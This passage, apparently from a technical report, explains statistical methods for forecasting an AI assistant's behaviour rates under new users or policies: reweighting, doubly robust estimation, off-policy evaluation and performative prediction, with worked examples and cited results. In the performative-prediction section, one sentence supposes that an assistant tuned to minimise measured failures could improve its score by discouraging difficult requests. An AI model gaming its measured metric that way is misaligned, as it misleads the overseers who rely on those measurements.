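Guerdan and colleagues train a model to output the weight directly, which avoids dividing one uncertain estimate by another. They use a loss they call a Riesz loss. In its simplest form, it is the average of w² over the source data minus twice the average of w over the target data. For homework, the loss is 0.20w² − 1.50w, which is lowest at w = 3.75. Their full version also corrects for people who drop out before rating a reply.

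### Clipping large weights

Analysts often cap large weights to stop a few records from dominating the estimate. Feng and colleagues set upper and lower limits on their app weights. The table shows the effect of a cap in the schools example, assuming that only the mix changes. The last column combines bias and standard error as √(bias² + SE²). All figures except the effective sample size are per 100,000.

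| Largest weight allowed | Forecast | Bias | Standard error | Effective sample size | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 317.5 | 0 | 24 | 68,800 | 24 |
| 3 | 303 | −15 | 22 | 76,300 | 27 |
| 2 | 273 | −44 | 20 | 94,400 | 49 |
| 1 | 217 | −101 | 15 | 137,300 | 102 |

Clipping the weights pulls the forecast back towards the old population. Here it makes the forecast worse at every limit, even though the effective sample size increases. Clipping would help with less data, because the standard error grows as the sample shrinks while the bias from clipping stays the same. With fewer than about 18,000 logged replies, a limit of 2 would give a smaller typical error than no limit.

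A gentler alternative is to raise every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = ½, the schools forecast is 228, with a standard error of 15. Zhang and colleagues average over several values of λ rather than choosing one, but they aim to fit a regression model that predicts well in the target population. If the model has the right form, it can learn the relationship between inputs and outcomes from either population. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting such a model to the source data without weights is optimal in the worst case. A simple weighted rate doesn't use a model of that relationship, so weakening the weights leaves the forecast partly based on the old mix of users.

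### Doubly robust estimation

A developer could therefore train a model, m(x), to predict from an input the chance that the grader will flag the reply, then average its predictions over the pilot's inputs. Doubly robust estimation starts with that average and uses the weighted logs to correct it:

R̂_T = (1/n_T) Σⱼ m(xⱼ) + (1/n_S) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) × [yᵢ − m(xᵢ)]

The first sum runs over target inputs and the second over graded logs. If the model is right, the errors in the second sum average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the second sum removes the model's average error. In either case the estimate is consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

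Suppose the model predicts a homework rate of 300 instead of 400, or the analyst gives homework a weight of 2 instead of 3.75. The results per 100,000 are:

| | Model alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model is wrong | 242.5 | 317.5 | 317.5 |
| Only the weights are wrong | 317.5 | 177.5 | 317.5 |
| Both are wrong | 242.5 | 177.5 | 282.5 |

(The figures for weights alone divide by the number of replies rather than by the sum of the weights.)

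When both the weights and the outcome model are wrong, the remaining error is the product of the two mistakes, scaled by homework's share of the logs: 0.20 × (2 − 3.75) × (400 − 300) = −35. Small mistakes in both leave a very small error. For valid confidence intervals, this product has to shrink faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows, which can happen even if each model improves fairly slowly.

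Doubly robust estimation no longer protects against error when the weights and the outcome model are both badly wrong. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) simulated a change in the population mix and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true value. When the weights were wrong but the outcome model was correct, the doubly robust interval contained it 94.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% for weighting alone. When both were wrong, the doubly robust figure fell to 0.75%.

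### A test with persona-prompted raters

Guerdan and colleagues tested doubly robust estimation on a related problem, predicting the average rating that a new population would give an assistant's replies. They had human ratings from the source population only, but persona ratings for both populations. Persona ratings come from asking a language model to rate a reply as a person of a given age, ethnicity and so on would. These ratings helped the outcome model predict the human ones.

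The researchers built three test sets in which they could control how much the populations differed. One was entirely synthetic. Another used 1,000 conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats with language models. Replies were rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100. The source conversations were on controversial topics, and the target conversations had no set topic. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, a safety dataset. Each conversation had 25 human ratings of how harmful the replies were, from 1 to 4. The source conversations each contained one type of harm, and the target conversations contained several. The researchers also changed the mix of raters to match US census figures and removed some ratings to imitate people dropping out.

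The table shows the error and how often the 95% interval contained the true value, both averaged over all the conditions tested, with 40 trials for each condition.

| Method | PRISM: error | PRISM: interval correct | DICES: error | DICES: interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
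| Average of persona ratings | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz weights | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction on both sets of real conversations, and on PRISM its estimate was off by a quarter of the scale. The formula used here doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, so badly scaled weights may explain much of the error. Either way, a developer should be wary of weights learned from text unless something else can correct their errors.

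The best method still fell short of 95% on DICES, the only dataset with real human ratings. The "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5. In the main tests, the researchers made the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the human ones. They also tested persona ratings generated by models on DICES. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 and GPT-4o Mini's at 0.23, and GPT-5's gave more reliable intervals.

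All the tests assumed that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate a given reply the same in both populations. The researchers also studied average scores, which are much easier to model than rare behaviours. The schools developer has so few flagged replies that it might have to build the outcome model on the three topics alone. The estimate would then be 317.5 again, so the doubly robust method would add nothing.

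### Choosing the population to match

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* notes that the choice of target determines which question the estimate answers. Zou wanted her survey to describe AI users as a group, so she multiplied the number of adults in each age and education band by the estimated share who use AI, based on figures from the Pew Research Center. She then raked her sample to the resulting totals.

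| Weighting | Effective sample size | ChatGPT is the main assistant | Gemini is the main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,999 | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| AI users, by age and education | About 1,800 | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| AI users, by age, education and industry | About 1,320 | 58.0% | 25.2% |
| All US adults | About 620 | 52.0% | 30.5% |

Adding industry to the weights changed four key estimates by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Switching the target to all adults changed them by 3.6 points and reduced the effective sample size by two-thirds, but all adults would be the wrong target because the respondents all use AI. The true figures are unknown, so the comparison shows only how sensitive the estimates are to the weighting, not how accurate they are.

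The schools developer also has to convert survey results from shares of pupils to shares of replies before using them as weights, because the behaviour rate is calculated per reply. If 75% of pupils use the assistant mainly for homework, homework's share of replies could be much higher or lower than 75%, depending on how long each kind of conversation lasts.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used census weights to rank AI models. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, ran the project under the name HUMAINE. Its 23,404 US and UK participants each chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models, and said which they preferred. The analysis gives each of 28 models an overall skill, θ, and adjustments, u, for how different age, ethnic and political groups rate it. Census shares, c, then weight the adjustments:

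θ_pop = θ + (1/√3) × (Σ c_age × u_age + Σ c_eth × u_eth + Σ c_pol × u_pol)

Like raking, this method uses separate totals for each feature. It also assumes that the features' effects add together, so it can't represent a preference found only among, say, older Republicans.

Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. This suggests that a ranking based on young users could mislead a company with older customers. But participants chose their own topics, so some of the difference may come from what each age group asked.

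The sample sizes also limit how finely analysts can divide such data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a larger release of HUMAINE, with 174,000 votes on 33 models. It kept only 15 models so that each group would have enough comparisons between them, which left 14,266 votes in the largest ethnic group and 1,392 in the smallest. Reweighting cannot make HUMAINE represent school pupils, because its youngest age group starts at 18. The preferences it records are a poor substitute for behaviour rates. Participants called a tie 65% of the time when comparing models on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner.

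### How far reweighting reaches

Reweighting works well when its assumptions hold exactly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tested it on 4,961 logged coding sessions by sampling short sessions twice as often as long ones, then using weights to correct the imbalance. The aim was to set an upper limit on the probability of a kind of failure that testing had not yet found. The limits held in 98.0% of runs with the skewed sample and 97.3% without it, both above the intended 95%. The assumptions held exactly in this test because the researchers had created the imbalance, and so knew the correct weights, and because the way they sampled a session did not affect its outcome.

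Real changes in users can involve more than a change in the mix of users. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a US online retailer whose model for predicting which customers would leave became much less accurate for people who joined after a marketing campaign. A later analysis found two kinds of shift, only one of which was a change in the composition of customers. Reweighting for composition would therefore not have been enough, just as correct topic weights weren't enough in the hidden-age example.

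Researchers can check how often this happens with multi-site replication projects, in which teams in many places run the same experiment. They can predict one site's result from another's and compare the prediction with the actual result. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) uses two such projects, covering 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Adjusting for participants' measured characteristics often left a substantial difference between sites, even though they followed the same procedure, and the adjusted confidence intervals contained the target site's result less often than they should have.

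They also found that, in standardised units, the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift. Because researchers can measure the covariate shift, this pattern could help them limit the unexplained difference. They propose widening the interval around the reweighted estimate to allow for a conditional shift up to the size of the covariate shift, in either direction. The resulting intervals are more reliable than those that assume no conditional shift.

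The same approach gives a very wide range for a rare behaviour. In the schools example, the new topic mix raises the rate by 172.5 per 100,000, about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the topic rates in the logs. But topic explains very little about which individual replies the grader flags, so the standard deviation remaining after accounting for topic is about 3,800 per 100,000. Allowing a conditional shift of 1.3 of these standard deviations would put the schools rate anywhere between zero and roughly 5,400 per 100,000. Jin and colleagues also don't intend their method for cases where recruitment has changed, as it does in moving from the general public to school pupils.

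A developer with several existing groups of customers could measure the typical error directly by reweighting one group's logs to match another group's topic mix, comparing the forecast with the second group's known rate, and repeating this for every pair. If nine in ten of those forecasts were within a factor of 1.8 of the known rate, 176 to 572 per 100,000 would be a more realistic range for schools than 271 to 364, which reflects only sampling error. Even the wider range could be too narrow if pupils differ from the existing groups more than those groups differ from one another.

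## Predicting user reactions from logged replies

Replay and reweighting can estimate what the assistant will write for pupils, but not what pupils will do next. Whether a programmer accepts an edit, a patient follows advice or a pupil comes back the next day depends on the reply they saw, and the log only records reactions to replies that users saw. Replay can't solve this partial-label problem, because nobody has reacted to the newly generated replies.

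Off-policy evaluation estimates how users would react to new replies without showing those replies to anyone. A policy is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability for a given input. The method weights each reaction recorded under the old policy by the reply's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

### An example with two replies

Suppose an assistant answers homework questions with either a full solution or a hint, and the developer wants to know how many users will return within a week. The old policy chooses at random and gives the solution 80% of the time, while the new policy would give it 40%. The log has 1,000 requests.

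| Reply | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Times shown | Users who returned | Weighted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 800 | 480 | 240 |
| Hint | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| All | 1 | 1 | | 1,000 | 560 | 480 |

The old probability of the reply that the user saw is its propensity. If xᵢ is the input and aᵢ the reply, the weight is

wᵢ = π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

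With yᵢ equal to 1 if the user returned and 0 otherwise, the inverse-propensity estimate is

V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ = 480 / 1,000 = 48%

The new policy should therefore lower the return rate from 56% to 48%. Here, the developer could also get this figure by averaging the two return rates, 60% and 40%, in the new proportions. The developer needs weights when the old probabilities vary with the request, for example because the assistant gave hints mostly on easy questions.

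Chance can distort the estimate. If the old policy had happened to give 230 hints instead of 200, with the same return rates, the weights would add up to 1,075 and the estimate would be 50.7%. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂_SNIPS = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ = 507 / 1,075 = 47.2%

This form has a small bias but usually varies less from sample to sample.

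The doubly robust form adds a model, m(x, a), of the reaction to each reply:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π_new(a | xᵢ) × m(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ × [yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

Suppose the model correctly predicts that 60% of users return after a solution but wrongly predicts that 50% return after a hint. The model alone would forecast 54%. In the original log, the 200 users who saw hints returned 10 percentage points less often than predicted. Each of these users has a weight of 3, so the correction is −6 points and the estimate is again 48%.

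### Where the propensities come from

Ideally, the system randomises its choice and logs the probability it used. An error in that probability can badly distort the forecast. If the system logged the chance of a hint as 10% instead of 20%, the inverse-propensity estimate would be 69%. If the old policy had never given hints, the log would contain no reactions to them.

Uniform randomisation, which Yahoo! used for its news articles, wastes data when there are many options. If a system chooses uniformly among 1,000 lessons and the new policy would use only ten of them, about 1% of the log is useful. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which the new policy uses the ten best options and small, uniformly randomised samples often produce estimates close to zero or one. A developer with a new policy in mind can collect more useful data by showing that policy's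 likely choices more often.

Without randomisation, the choice of reply may reflect something about the user that also affects their reaction. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes short summaries, chooses a model known for them, and then rates it highly. The ratings come from people who chose the model, so they may overstate how much everyone else would like it.

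### Choosing among a few options

Off-policy evaluation works best when the system chooses from a short list, such as a few prompts, models or lessons. Even an assistant that writes free text makes some such choices. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, kept the text generator fixed and evaluated a health coach's decisions about whether to use a tool, such as web search, and whether to answer briefly or in detail.

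A policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, which combined satisfaction with a measure of tool success and engagement, using weights that depended on the user's health literacy. But it had the lowest score on the unweighted measure of tool success and engagement alone. For users with low health literacy and high confidence, it did worse on both measures than a policy of never using tools. These results are only a demonstration. The study had seven users and 280 rated replies, so its four user groups averaged fewer than two people each. The researchers also had to estimate the propensities afterwards.

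Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, studied how to choose prompts for personalised film descriptions using feedback such as clicks. When there are many candidate prompts, each has few reactions, so the researchers shared information between prompts that produce similar sentences.

### Tutoring logs and students who drop out

*Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to lessons, where the system chooses the difficulty of the next exercise and the log records whether the student solved it. The paper uses four datasets from tutoring systems, the largest with 100,000 students and almost 3 million answers.

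The researchers first estimated each student's ability and each exercise's difficulty with the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. Correct answers earn more reward on harder exercises, and wrong answers earn nothing. They then estimated how likely the old system was to assign each difficulty level to a student of a given ability, separately for each round (the first exercise, the second and so on).

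Each student's estimated ability stays fixed, but the mix of abilities changes from round to round. Some students drop out, and those who remain may be more able or more motivated. Students who answer more questions also have more precise ability estimates, which spread further from the average. To correct for the changing mix, Girard and colleagues multiply two ratios:

w = [p\*(x) / p_t(x)] × [π_new(a | x) / π_t(a | x)]

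Here x is estimated ability, a is difficulty and t is the round. The first ratio adjusts the mix of students in round t to match a reference mix, p\*, taken from the first half of the rounds. The second adjusts for the new policy's choice of difficulty. This corrects for dropout only to the extent that estimated ability explains who stays. If motivated students stay longer and also solve more exercises than others of the same ability, some bias remains.

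The table gives self-normalised estimates for students whose data the researchers had not used to train the new policies.

| Dataset | Existing policy | Best new policy | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix (digital skills) | 2.17 | 3.02 | 39% |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 24% |
| RoboMission (programming) | 1.98 | 2.43 | 22% |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 7% |

The old ASSISTments 2009 system assigned a narrow range of difficulties, so its log contains little evidence about harder exercises. A developer who relied on the Rasch model alone would have expected an improvement, because it predicted that its ideal policy would score 0.79. The estimate from the weighted log was 0.54, below the existing system's score.

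The Pix results illustrate the error in the weighting itself. The policy that Pix followed in its final round had a reference value of 1.98. The plain inverse-propensity estimate was 1.78, about 10% too low, and the self-normalised estimate was 2.17, about 10% too high. Pix had made exercises much harder over time, so early rounds contained few of the choices typical of the last one. Girard and colleagues also had to exclude the first round, in which every student got the same exercise.

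No students have used the new policies, and a student can solve a hard exercise without learning from it. The evaluation also estimates ability from a student's whole history, which a live system would not have for a new student.

### Why long replies break the method

A chat assistant's full replies are much harder to handle because the same reply rarely occurs twice. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio per token, so small differences between the models build up over hundreds of tokens.

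To estimate roughly how quickly this happens, let s be the standard deviation of the log ratio for one token and T the number of tokens.

1. If the token log ratios are independent, their sum has a variance of Ts².
2. If the sum is roughly normal, the weight follows a lognormal distribution. Its average must be 1, as it always is when the old model could have written anything the new one might.
3. The squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their variance divided by the square of their mean) is then exp(Ts²) − 1.
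4. The effective sample size, as a share of the log, is 1 / (1 + squared coefficient of variation), or exp(−Ts²).

An s of 0.1 means that the two models typically differ by about 10% in the probability they give a token.

| Reply length | Effective share of the log, s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 74% | 30% |
| 100 tokens | 37% | 2% |
| 300 tokens | 5% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% | Practically zero |

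With 100,000 logged replies of 300 tokens, the developer would have the equivalent of about 5,000 records at s = 0.1 and less than one at s = 0.2. Both assumptions are simplifications. If a new model tends to approach a question differently, many of its token probabilities shift together, and the loss is larger than the table shows. The lognormal assumption is least reliable for the rare, very large weights that matter most.

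*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) studied the problem using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The logged replies came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The study compared this model with four others: an identical copy, a copy with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a version that gave deliberately unhelpful replies. The effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% for the three changed systems. It was only 26% for the identical copy, which should have had 100%, so the token probabilities themselves were unreliable.

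The researchers then used each method to say which of two systems was better.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | 38% |
| Smoothed weights | 47% |
| Fresh replies, scored by a cheap model | 91% |
| Fresh replies, with the cheap model's scores corrected | 94% |
| Doubly robust, with smoothed weights and corrected scores | 94% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Smoothing raised the effective sample size above 80% but didn't make the rankings useful, because it couldn't add replies the old model had rarely written. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking what share of the log resembles the new system's typical replies, and relying on weights only if that share is above 70%. It was 80% for the copy and between 19% and 49% for the changed systems. Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still work for short outputs, nearly identical models and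 choices between tools.

Most outside auditors couldn't calculate these weights. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let customers obtain the probability that a chat model would assign to an existing reply.

Their best method generates new replies and predicts the reaction to them, so the hard part becomes the prediction. This test used a quality score from GPT-5 as the reaction, and the researchers corrected the cheap model's scores using a sample of GPT-5's. The correction worked for most systems but overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest checking it on 50 to 200 labelled replies from each new system. The test shows that reweighting long replies fails, but it didn't measure how well a model can predict whether real users will return.

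*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) keeps the human reactions but matches replies by meaning instead of exact wording. It converts each prompt and reply into an embedding, then weights the old replies so that as a group they resemble the new model's replies. It uses these weights to correct the predictions of several small language models. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in estimating how often people in Chatbot Arena would prefer a model's reply to a competitor's.

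| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Probability weights alone | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust, with probability weights | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Predictions corrected with equal weights | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Predictions corrected by matching meaning | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Xiang and colleagues lacked token probabilities and estimated the ratios with a classifier, so their comparison doesn't test exact probability weights. Matching by meaning also assumes that the predictions are wrong by similar amounts for similar replies. This assumption could fail for code, where one wrong character can decide whether a programmer accepts an edit. Matching by meaning also covers only single replies. For agents, which act over many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a simulator from the logs instead of calculating ratios.

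### A new system and new users together

The schools developer may want to change the policy and the users at the same time. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, study this joint problem, with the example of a company that tests advertisements in one region before expanding to others. Each record's weight is the product of a ratio for the users and a ratio for the reply:

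w(x, a) = [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)]

In the running example, homework requests have a weight of 3.75 and hints a weight of 3, so a hint on a homework question counts 11.25 times. Weighting also reduces precision. The new topic mix alone leaves about 34% of the effective sample, and the new reply policy alone leaves 50%. If the policy chooses replies with the same probabilities for every topic, these fractions multiply, leaving 17%.

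Kato and colleagues build a doubly robust estimate from the combined weight and a model of reactions. Even if the developer knows the old reply probabilities exactly, the weight may be wrong, because the developer still has to estimate how the users differ. The usual doubly robust estimate leaves out the user ratio, so it is right only if the model of reactions is right.

The tests were small and used classification datasets converted into logs of choices and rewards, with no real users. Weighting alone varied widely in accuracy. In one test on satellite images, its mean squared error was 0.022, compared with 0.154 for the new doubly robust estimate, but in one on vehicle shapes it was 0.568, compared with 0.029.

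The method also assumes that new users react like old users with the same recorded inputs. This assumption is stronger for reactions than for replies, because a person's reaction also depends on who they are. If only 20% of new pupils returned after a hint, instead of the 40% in the logs, the new policy's return rate would be 36% rather than the estimated 48%, even with perfect weights.

A small experiment with pupils would avoid that assumption. Jin and Syrgkanis show how to estimate users' reactions to each model using only an experiment that assigns models at random and a simulator that generates each model's replies. The experiment shows how people react to a given reply to a given input, and the simulator shows how often each model would produce that reply. Old logs with self-selected users can make the estimate more precise, but it doesn't depend on them. The result holds for single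 exchanges, for replies similar to those in the experiment, and for the population that took part.

Such a pilot can be fairly small because returning is much more common than misbehaviour. If 500 pupils got solutions and 500 got hints, and about 60% and 40% of them returned, respectively, the developer would know the difference to within about 6 percentage points.

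## When users adapt to the system

That pilot would show how many pupils come back, but not what they ask for when they do. People learn what an assistant does well and change their requests to suit it. Logs from an old model can therefore misrepresent the inputs a new model will receive, even if the same people use both.

### More failures from a better model

Suppose users of an office assistant delegate a whole task in 20 of every 100 turns and ask questions in the rest. The assistant fails at 4% of delegated tasks, which gives 0.8 failures per 100 turns. A new model fails at 2%, so replaying the old conversations through it predicts 0.4 failures per 100 turns. But users find the new model more dependable and start delegating tasks in 50 of every 100 turns, so the real rate is 50 × 2% = 1.0 failures per 100 turns.

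| Failures per 100 turns | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old requests (20% delegated) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| New requests (50% delegated) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5, and it predicts that the rate would fall when it actually rose. The better model lowered the rate by 0.4, but the extra delegation raised it by 0.6.

Replay did predict the failure rate per delegated task correctly. Someone deciding whether to hand over a task needs that rate, but a company that has to repair the damage needs the total number of failures. If the developer had known the new share of delegated turns in advance, they could have corrected the forecast by weighting each delegated turn by 2.5 and every other turn by 0.625.

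Knowing the share might still not be enough. Users probably delegated their easiest tasks first, so the extra 30 tasks could be harder than the 20 in the logs. If the new model failed at 4% of the extra tasks, the total would be 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 failures per 100 turns.

### Performative prediction

Social scientists have long studied forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the problem for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

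Machine learning usually assumes that data comes from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss, ℓ, on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

They also define a decoupled risk, in which one model produces the data and another model faces it:

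DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, replay estimates DPR(old, new), which is 0.4 per 100 turns in the delegation example. The developer wants to know PR(new), which is 1.0 per 100 turns.

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data would change nothing. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

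Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the stable model and the optimal one with a biased coin. The coin has a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and the model estimates the probability of heads as ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ / (1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ / (1 − 2ε).

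When μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often the coin lands heads. The optimal model predicts an 83% chance, but the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal model describes the coin less accurately, yet its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions make the coin more predictable. Similarly, an assistant tuned to minimise measured failures could improve its score by discouraging difficult requests.

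### When retraining settles

Developers often deal with changing data by retraining. In the coin example, retraining moves a model from θ = 0 to 0.20, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result using three quantities:

- ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
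- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data changes.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which makes the best model for any given data clearly better than its neighbours.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges to that model if ε < γ/β. Informally, this means people must react weakly enough to small changes in the model. Under an extra condition on the loss, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

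If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A developer might get into a similar cycle by loosening an assistant's restrictions whenever the logs show little misuse and tightening them whenever the logs show a lot, since misuse may be low only because the restrictions are tight.

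These conditions are of limited practical use for a chat assistant. A large language model's loss doesn't have the required curvature, and nobody knows D(θ) before release. Users may also react sharply to a small change, for example by delegating nothing at a 4% failure rate and almost everything at 2%. Even if retraining is guaranteed to settle, the developer still doesn't know what the behaviour rate will be when it does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms that produce models suited to the data they bring about, which is a different problem from forecasting that data before release.

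### People who adapt on purpose

The same framework covers people who change their inputs to get a better decision. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who adjust features such as their number of open credit lines, while features such as age stay fixed. In the simulation, these adjustments make applicants look less risky in the bank's data but don't affect whether they repay.

Some users similarly adjust their requests to get around restrictions. The logs contain their attempts against the old system, including many that they refined until they worked. When a new system blocks those attempts, replay shows a large improvement, but users will then look for new ways around the restrictions and share what they find. Forecasts of deliberate misuse based on replay will therefore tend to be too low, and the error may grow in the weeks after release.

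### When logs can reveal the effect

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when past data is enough to learn how a prediction affects an outcome. If X is a person's features, Ŷ the prediction and Y the outcome, they want to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

For a lender, M is the average default rate among applicants with features x if the lender assigned them all the risk score ŷ. An analyst who knew M could use it to predict default rates under a new model's scores before releasing the model.

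Ignoring the effect of a model's predictions on outcomes adds error when the model changes. In a simple case where this effect is linear, the extra error grows with the square of the effect's strength and with the average squared difference between the old and new models' predictions. Doubling either the strength or every difference therefore roughly quadruples the extra error.

To learn M, the log must at least record the old predictions. Even then, a model that always gives the same score to people with the same features makes the problem unsolvable in general. If every applicant with a low income got a high interest rate, the data can't show whether income or the rate caused the defaults. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations that help:

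- The old model's predictions included some randomness, so similar people got different predictions. The new model's predictions must fall within the range that the old model might have given.
- The old model was more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. A bend in the outcomes that matches a bend in the model's scores then points to the scores as the cause.
- The predictions fell into separate classes, such as "approve" and "reject", so people just above and just below a threshold were almost identical but got different treatment.

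The last two situations also require the effects of the features and the prediction to add together. In tests on census data with simulated effects, including the old prediction as an input made forecasts more reliable in all three situations, but worse when none of them applied. The researchers advise against using such models to judge large updates, and suggest gradual changes that stay close to the old model.

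The method assumes that the inputs, X, stay the same. It could help predict whether a user will accept an answer, but it could not directly predict how many tasks they will delegate next month. A developer could try treating next month's delegation as the outcome. If the old assistant sometimes chose at random between a stronger and a weaker model, the developer could check in the log whether users who got the stronger one later delegated more. Without random assignment, the comparison would be misleading, because users with easier tasks see fewer failures and may delegate more whichever model they get.

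### Newer theory

In the original framework, a given model always produces the same data, no matter when the developer releases it. But real users take time to learn, and their needs change for other reasons, such as exams. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) allow the data to change in response to both the model and outside events. They redefine stable and optimal models so that these can change over time, and work out when repeated retraining can keep up with them.

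*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the limit on how strongly people react and proves that a learning algorithm reaches stability under any distribution map if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. No single model is stable in the example that alternates between 1 and 0, so the stable outcome there is presumably a mixture of models.

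*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) contains the result closest to the schools problem. Its example is a hypothetical navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before offering it to the whole Bay Area. Drivers avoid routes where the app predicts congestion, so the predictions change traffic during the test and will change it again after the full release. The company wants to know how large the model's error could be across all drivers.

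The researchers derive limits on that error from the number of drivers in the test, n, and the number who changed their route because of the predictions, m. They use m/n to estimate how strongly the wider population will react. In the worst case, the behaviour of drivers in the test confirms the predictions, while that of the wider population contradicts them. The more a model changes people's behaviour, the less reliably its developer can learn about them from the test.

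A successful pilot is therefore weaker evidence for the schools developer if pupils changed their habits a lot during it. For example, volunteers in enthusiastic schools might learn to ask for hints, while pupils elsewhere learn to ask for finished essays.

### The prompt-adaptation experiment

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much users' adaptation contributes when a model improves. In December 2023, they recruited 2,059 people online and asked each to reproduce a target image by describing it to an image generator. The 15 target images came from business, graphic design and architecture. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top 20%.

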